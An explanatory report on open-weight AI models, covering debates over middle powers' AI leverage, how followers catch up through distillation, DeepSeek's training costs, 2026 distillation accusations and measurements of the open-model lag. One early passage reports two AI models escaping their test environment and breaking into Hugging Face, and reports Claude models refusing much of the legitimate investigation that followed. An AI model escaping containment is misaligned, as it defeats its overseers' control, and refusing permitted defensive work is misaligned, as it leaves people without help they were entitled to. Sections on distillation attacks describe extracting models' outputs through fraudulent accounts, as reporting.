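# Open-Weight AI Models, Fast Followers and the Power of States Without Frontier Developers

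## Two views of where power over AI lies

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best-known families, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, come from Chinese companies. Meta and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France have released others. More than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to an OECD count in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

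Only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Most states have no such company to tax, regulate or call on in an emergency. Some analysts conclude that these states will have to accept terms set abroad. Others reply that a state loses little if it can download a nearly as good model some months later, and that influence will go to whoever puts AI to use. The two sides disagree partly about what a state gains from a downloaded model.

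### What a download contains

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output misses its target, over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

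Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, to adapt it to a task such as legal drafting or to a language it handles badly. Inference means running the model to produce an answer. It needs computing hardware every time, and "reasoning" models need more of it because they generate intermediate steps before they reply.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training but pays for inference and any fine-tuning, which can still be expensive. The files of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so running it requires data-centre hardware.

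With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer or its licensed host can see the traffic, refuse requests, change the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machines, so sensitive data does not have to leave them. Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing the weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can take the files down, but copies survive, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Users can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

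An incident in July 2026 shows why this control matters. Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The staff then turned to a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts.

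Open-weight does not mean open source. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. The digital ministers of the G7 adopted a vocabulary for these differences on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness* (2026). It has four tiers:

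- open source AI with open data: weights, code and full training data, under an open source licence
- open source AI: the same, except that a detailed description may replace data that the developer cannot legally or technically share
- open weights AI: weights and the code needed to run them, under an open source licence
- weights available AI: weights and running code, under a licence that restricts use

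People usually call models in both of the last two tiers "open-weight", and the line between the tiers is not always clear. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. This condition is light, but it is arguably enough to move K2 down a tier.

A model can also change category. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that customers could at first use it only through Moonshot's own services, with the weights promised for later. K3 was therefore a closed model for eleven days, until Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class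 Model*).

| Date | Release | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Bengio and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Willison |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Bengio and colleagues |
| About June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, as a service | Beijing government |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3, weights | Lv |

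### The case that the builders hold the power

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made this case at most length, across several essays. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. The best model, and not merely a good one, decides economic and military outcomes.
2. Very few companies, in two countries, can build it.
3. Those companies and their governments control who may use it.
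4. So every other state takes the rules and terms it is given.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht starts by assuming that AI progress continues, that American developers collect most of the gains and that AI comes to dominate both the economy and statecraft. He then asks what follows for the 193 countries without a frontier developer. In *Import Imperatives*, he claims only decent odds that states will need the very best AI for some purposes, but he thinks those odds are high enough that a responsible government should not forgo access.

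Leicht supports the first premise by arguing that in cyber defence, financial trading and some large service markets, there may be no fixed level of AI capability that is good enough, because the level needed depends on the opponent's AI. A ministry defending a power grid, for example, needs a model about as good as the attacker's, whereas one translating forms only needs a model that translates well, whatever its neighbours use. He extends the argument to ordinary administration, where regulators and courts may receive more machine-written filings and legal challenges than they can process with weaker tools.

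The second premise rests on capital, energy, chips and talent, and on the revenue from current models that funds the next ones. Leicht's main targets are middle powers, states such as the UK, Japan or Canada that have real economic and administrative capacity but no frontier developer. He writes that their most ambitious projects promise to reach the computing capacity America had last year. But the barrier is more political and financial than physical. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Leicht estimates that a joint frontier effort by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. The G7 without the United States could find that sum, but treasuries would have to borrow it for a speculative venture that Washington could obstruct.

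In *Cut Off* (May 2026), the main text for the third premise, Leicht expects access to frontier models to become scarce and selective. Developers will vet customers to prevent misuse and to stop competitors from copying their models. Chips are scarce, and serving each additional customer takes up chip capacity, whereas another copy of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing. Once the US government supervises releases, it can also trade access for concessions on other matters. American restrictions on several models in 2026 were the first real cases to support the argument. *Import Imperatives* warns that suppliers could also raise prices or throttle supply without cutting off access entirely.

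Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reaches a similar conclusion by slightly different reasoning. It argues that countries that build the leading models, control computing power and own the platforms will shape the terms on which others take part in the world economy. It also includes countries that integrate AI into the physical economy, so it treats using AI as a source of power too.

Leicht accepts that use matters. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies, but they mean frontier AI. Leicht and his critics disagree about whether a state can succeed at this with a model from the tier just below the frontier.

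### The case that power follows use

The opposing argument also has four steps, and each denies a premise of the first.

1. New capabilities reach downloadable models within months. Few companies can build the best model first, but the capability does not stay scarce, so the small number of builders matters less than it seems.
2. Most of AI's value arises in use, from fitting models to hospitals, factories and armies. This denies that possession of the best model decides outcomes.
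3. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its user, which denies that the builders control access.
4. So influence moves to the states that deploy AI widely and set the standards for its use. They make rules as well as take them.

Späth (2026) states the early steps most clearly in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis that the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) published in July in cooperation with the Austrian defence ministry. Späth compares the relation between closed and open models to a rubber band. Leading companies stretch the gap by spending heavily, and open models then snap back towards them, largely through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He therefore sees two races. For the United States and China, the frontier is decisive, and the losses from coming second compound. Everyone else can have AI that is sufficient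 for targeting, logistics, economic automation and public administration without building a frontier model.

His military examples do not all support this as well as he suggests. Ukrainian drones that lock onto targets with on-board computing are good evidence that a state without a frontier developer can gain from AI. But the Pentagon's Maven system, which helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours, ran on Claude, a closed model from a frontier company. That case shows how much a state with frontier developers gained from a frontier model, but not whether a downloadable model would have been good enough.

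There is also a gap between the first step and the third. A government can keep using weights on its own servers indefinitely, but having one model does not entitle it to the next. This hardly matters for translating forms, but in a contest with an adversary who keeps upgrading, a model that isn't updated loses value every month. The security a government gets from downloaded models therefore depends on a steady supply of new ones. Leicht doubts that the supply will last, since fast followers (developers that reproduce frontier capabilities within months) are falling behind in computing power and Chinese firms seem to be retreating from open release. The publication of K3's weights is one counterexample. Späth concedes that the rubber band is "an empirical observation about the recent past, not a structural law", and that states relying on open models could be left stranded if distillation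 stopped working.

The fourth step needs the most additional support, because being able to use AI freely does not in itself give a state influence over others. Späth does not claim that it does. He argues that states outside the United States and China still depend on foreign chips and computing power, and that their real choice is among forms of "managed dependency". Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop that Stanford researchers held with the Carnegie Endowment, comes closer to the fourth step. It considers a "third stack", a set of AI systems built on open models and varied hardware as an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. The memo calls this viable only if a coalition of middle powers agrees on standards for buying and deploying AI and pools its purchasing power. It predicts collective action problems and possible American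 efforts to break up the coalition with bilateral deals.

The Stanford memo describes two possible futures, a runaway frontier and a competitive open ecosystem, and treats which one will emerge as a central uncertainty for national strategy. It also notes that governments have often not worked out which of their uses need frontier AI and which can run on "good enough" AI. Much of the disagreement between Späth and Leicht is probably about this distinction, so Späth can be right about tax offices while Leicht is right about cyber defence in the same country at the same time.

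### Who gains, and who shapes the dangerous systems

Both arguments are mostly about which states gain from AI by growing richer, defending themselves better and governing well with it. A separate question is who can affect how the most dangerous systems are built. That question concerns catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of critical systems or a lasting loss of human control.

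Leicht drew the distinction in a commentary, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He wrote that policy made where AI is developed has outsized leverage over the whole world, while the many economies that build no frontier systems still matter greatly for what AI does to people's lives. A health ministry that runs its hospitals' record-keeping on Qwen may gain a good deal. But even if every step of the case for use is true, the ministry gets no say over whether a company in California tests its next model for the ability to help make biological weapons, how well that company guards the weights, or whether it trains the model at all.

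A state can also have some influence over who builds AI without leading in its use. The Dutch company ASML supplies almost all of the world's lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, so Dutch export licences affect who can train large models. But Späth describes how Washington used ASML's reliance on American components to press the Netherlands into refusing licences for exports to China.

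Debates among middle powers tend to focus on what they can gain from AI. The Stanford memo finds that discussions of AI sovereignty rarely centre on shared catastrophic threats, and that governments worry more about dependence, market concentration and political subordination. Some of this focus is deliberate. In January 2026 Leicht urged people who work on AI safety in middle powers to turn from global governance to national interests, an argument that *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?* presented for discussion.

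Open-weight models affect how dangerous systems get built only if the released weights include the dangerous capabilities. If they do, anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model is also building them, and control over a few frontier companies no longer addresses the whole risk.

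## How followers catch up

Developers of open-weight models have mostly not fallen steadily behind their rivals, even with a tenth of the computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Open-weight models* that their best releases have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026.

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power, or compute, than two Chinese followers combined, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which trades abroad as Z.ai and makes the GLM models), according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The paper examines ways a follower might compensate, and tests whether each helps the poorer company more than the richer one, since a method that saves both the same proportion of compute leaves the gap tenfold.

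### Ideas, time, people and borrowed weights

Followers can copy a good deal from what others publish, and sometimes a demonstration is enough. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. It didn't publish the method, but several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI also cites a biology case in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, in seven months from limited public information. The team's version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

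Publications rarely list what failed, and a follower still has to find out what works on its own data and hardware. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The final run may then take another three months. The leaders also read the followers' papers and copy from them.

Waiting also reduces the compute a follower needs, because algorithms and training data improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a follower that starts a year late needs roughly a third of the leader's compute. Followers also make some improvements themselves. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's new architecture yields 2.5 times as much capability per unit of compute, The Decoder reported. But a follower that uses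 these savings to match last year's capability is still behind. The leaders apply the same improvements to far more compute, and some improvements, including the transformer design behind current language models, save more at larger scale.

Followers can hire researchers who have the know-how that papers leave out, but they are probably at a disadvantage in recruiting them. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the American labs pay about twice as much even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

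A follower can also start from another developer's published weights, if the licence allows it. That developer has already fixed the model's size, design and most of its knowledge, so the follower may have to wait for the next release to get a large improvement. This method is most useful when combined with distillation.

### Distillation step by step

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small "student" network to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" produced, instead of only the correct answer.

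Write p(v) for the teacher's probability for token v at some position, and q(v) for the student's. In the form now usual, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

**L = Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]**

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Training adds up this loss over all positions. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and his colleagues also used a "temperature" setting to flatten both sets of probabilities, so that the student learned more from the small differences among the teacher's unlikely answers.

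Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens, while the student assigns them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The loss is about 0.40 (with natural logarithms), and training adjusts all three of the student's probabilities at once.

Someone who uses a closed model through its API generally sees the text and not the full probabilities. The student then learns from the token y that the teacher actually wrote:

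**L = −log q(y)**

If the teacher wrote the first token, this loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. The formula is the same one that developers use for ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers in place of human ones. Averaged over many samples of the teacher's writing, it equals the first loss (without the temperature) plus a constant that the student cannot change, so both versions train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. The text version needs more samples because each position gives the student one token instead of a full set of probabilities. Strictly speaking, only the first version is distillation, but in the current disputes the word nearly always refers to the second.

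To distil a model, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the answers that fail a check and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful for training, which is why closed developers now tend to show only a summary of it. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries many tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Most large developers use similar methods to make cheaper versions of their own models.

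### DeepSeek's experiment with R1

The best-documented public test of the text version comes from DeepSeek, which used its own model as the teacher. To make R1, DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, using problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and code. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the algorithm, GRPO, reinforced those that scored above the group's average. This comparison removed the need to train a separate scoring network, as older methods did. The first result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the reasoning readable and produced R1.

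The researchers then gathered about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems that R1 had answered correctly and the rest general tasks such as writing. They fine-tuned six small Qwen and Llama models on these, with no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI describes the experiment as one that used the teacher's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes plain fine-tuning on text. The paper gives these scores:

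| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
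| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

The last row is the control. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher model, and it did much worse on AIME than the copy trained only on R1's answers. For a model of that size, training on a stronger model's answers worked better than extensive reinforcement learning.

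But no student model matched R1, and the smallest scored far below it on every benchmark except MATH-500. Its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The two smallest Qwen models scored high on MATH-500 partly because they were built from versions already specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

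### What DeepSeek's training cost

When R1 came out in January 2025, many commentators reported that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for under $6 million. That figure came from the technical report on V3, published the month before. It is the total hours that DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips spent on training, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek did not publish the equivalent figures for R1 until September 2025, in a supplement to its paper in *Nature*.

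| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1: making fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $0.08 million |

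The famous $5.6 million was the cost of training V3, and building R1 on top of it added about $0.3 million. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that the servers available to DeepSeek had cost about $1.6 billion. That is an outsider's guess, but a developer can run a 2,048-chip training job for two months on $5.6 million only if it already has the cluster or someone to rent it from.

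The figure was misleading mainly because people compared it with American companies' entire budgets. It would be fairer to compare one training run with another. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times that for o1. If these estimates are about right, DeepSeek did train its model efficiently, partly because of good engineering. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at low precision, which is faster.

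It is harder to estimate how much DeepSeek gained from other companies' models. The *Nature* supplement says that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pre-training.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract American models' capabilities, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude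 in China, complained that the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

In September it published much higher counts and more names in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
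| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu | not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

OpenAI followed on 30 September with an account of a campaign that sent 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning (Downing, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, 2026). It tied part of the campaign to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

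DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February allegations. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the American accusations and stressed Beijing's respect for intellectual property, TechRadar reported. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, gave the fullest reply in June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter. He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", as Chen and Zhang reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) for the state-run Global Times. In its September report, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on transcripts bought from data vendors. American critics objected that AI companies themselves train on other people's work. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusation alongside Anthropic's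 own copyright settlement.

Outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind these numbers, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it uses its findings to argue for chip controls. Still, the allegations are specific and unlikely to be wholly wrong. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to named researchers and matched MiniMax's traffic to that company's published product plans.

The US government at first responded to distillation mostly with words. In April the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would worry China's labs. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts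 what American firms may sell to listed companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation for Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

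On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Ten days later, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China was threatening countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

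### How much distillation explains

The joint advisory describes distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic says the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part", but neither description quantifies how much distillation contributed.

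A rough calculation from the alleged numbers suggests that Claude's answers could have helped some companies more than others. For comparison, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples from R1 came to about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI assumes around 10,000 tokens per exchange with Claude, which puts MiniMax's total at 100 billion tokens or more. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that is enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. On the same assumption, the 150,000 exchanges DeepSeek was accused of in February come to only 1.5 billion tokens. That could have taught a model some specific skills but hardly explains DeepSeek's whole position, although DeepSeek may have used other companies' models as well. The September counts are large enough to matter for almost any company. But they overstate the training data, because Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek were also passing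 some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own.

The other approach is to ask how much compute distillation can save. On single benchmarks, the saving can be very large. Models distilled from R1 reached some MATH scores with a hundredth or less of the usual pre-training compute. The saving looks smaller across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only one of the reasons. In what it calls a weak guess, Epoch AI estimates that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it. It also expects distilled models to look better on popular benchmarks than they are in general use, and doubts that a company can get strong reasoning across many kinds of task without doing its own large-scale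 reinforcement learning.

Kimi K3 fits this pattern. It scored close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in mathematics and in an independent British test of its cyber skills. The Decoder noted that both gaps could point to distillation. They could also reflect what Moonshot chose to train for.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the closest comparison case. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for the compute that went into it, as one would expect if the company had to develop for itself what others copied. But this is one company and one guess, and ByteDance differs from the start-ups in many other ways.

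Making distillation harder seems to slow a good follower without stopping it. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

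### What followers cannot get around

A company can distil only a model that it can query. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Once a model is available, a distiller can start collecting its outputs almost immediately. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Training the student model still takes weeks or months. If a leader keeps its best model private for half a year, a distiller starts half a year later, though it can work on its own methods in the meantime.

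Developers can also make a model harder to distill while still selling it, by hiding its reasoning, checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious requests. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on distilling Claude Fable's cyber skills after safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A careful developer can therefore protect its own lead, but followers can keep learning from whichever strong model has the weakest protection.

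Chips are the other constraint. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the American export limits of 2022, but the United States banned its sale to China in 2023. Chinese developers have since relied on older stock, domestic chips, smuggling and rented data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 targets these rentals. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes data centres check whether companies from embargoed countries own or control their customers. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, and that the rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027.

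Followers that use distillation still need chips. The student model has to be trained, and in reinforcement learning it has to generate huge numbers of attempts, which takes the same hardware as serving customers. A follower short of chips must choose between serving its users and building its next model. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure after that because China may catch up in making its own chips.

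## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months depends on how it defines catching up. A stricter definition gives six months on the same scores. The lag is mostly longer than four months on tests of hacking skill and on tests whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Measuring the lag requires a scale that fits both old and new models, and no single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) provides one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is the product of a particular era. Today's models get nearly everything right on many tests from 2023, but current tests are so hard that models from that year would get very little right.

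Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, sets out the method, item response theory. Exam designers use it to estimate the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In its usual form,

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. All benchmarks share one scale, so a model does not have to take every test. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

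The May 2026 study covers every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI takes three steps:

1. Pick the open-weight model with the highest score available by that date.
2. Go back through the models that held the overall record, and find the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than this open model.
3. Count the days since then.

The lag is the average of these counts. Scores are estimates, so the second step needs a rule for uncertainty. Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random sample from all its benchmark results, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates every model's score for each sample. If the open model beats the old record-holder in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

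On 28 May, the best open model in the table was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. That is above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. If K2.6 must have the higher score to count as caught up, the last date that qualifies is 17 November, the day before that release, and the lag is 192 days. The 5% rule can give a shorter lag. If K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in 10% of the samples, the next frontier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, in 6% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% (invented figures), it has caught up with everything before Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February, and the lag falls to 113 days.

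Over the whole period, open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months under the 5% rule and six months under the stricter rule. The gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points. But the earlier average covered almost three years and the new one only five months, so one slow release could account for much of the change.

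### From points to months

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12), and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals six to nine and a half months. A four-month gap would be fewer than 5 points.

The missing 3 points or so come mostly from the 5% rule, which favors the open model when scores are uncertain. K2.6's score was considerably uncertain, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Four months is therefore the age of the newest record-holder that the best open model might match, and six or seven months is the age of the one it probably matches. A ministry choosing a model to rely on should plan with the longer figure, and someone preparing for a dangerous capability to spread should use the shorter one.

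Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. GPT-5.5 Pro led K2.6 by just under 8 points in the May table and by almost 11 in a later table that runs to August, although neither model had changed.

If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a wider gap in capability, because the gap is the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, that pace was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has been about 15 since. A four-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of 2.7 points and now means a gap of 5. To stay 2.7 points behind, followers would have had to cut their lag to about two months.

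Something similar happens with the length of task that a model can complete, which the nonprofit METR measures by how long the task takes a skilled person. If this length doubles every d months, an open model that lags by L months can handle tasks shorter than the frontier's by a factor of

**2^(L/d)**

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can, so when the closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the open one can complete a task of about seven hours. If the length doubled every 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, the open model would manage only about four hours.

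### Other measurements of the lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the gap differently. For each major open release, he finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, then counts the days since. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

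K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because 29 days had passed without a better open model. An average over every day, such as Epoch AI's, includes these waits, but measuring only on release days omits them. It therefore understates the lag for a state that has to use the best open model available on any given day.

A single closed model can also shift the measured lag by weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 95 days before K3's weights appeared. But GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored one point higher than K3 on Epoch AI's index on 5 March, which would make the lag 144 days. Without that model, Epoch AI's scores would also give a lag of 95 days.

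Trend lines through such data are even less reliable. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's headline index to reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat. Raschka measured the 93-day lag on the day the gap was projected to close.

Three more measurements cover only cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate cyber index that Epoch AI maintains. Lyptus Research compared models on 291 offensive tasks, as reported by The Decoder. The table also includes a comparison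 of 17 benchmarks that separates public tests from private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish.

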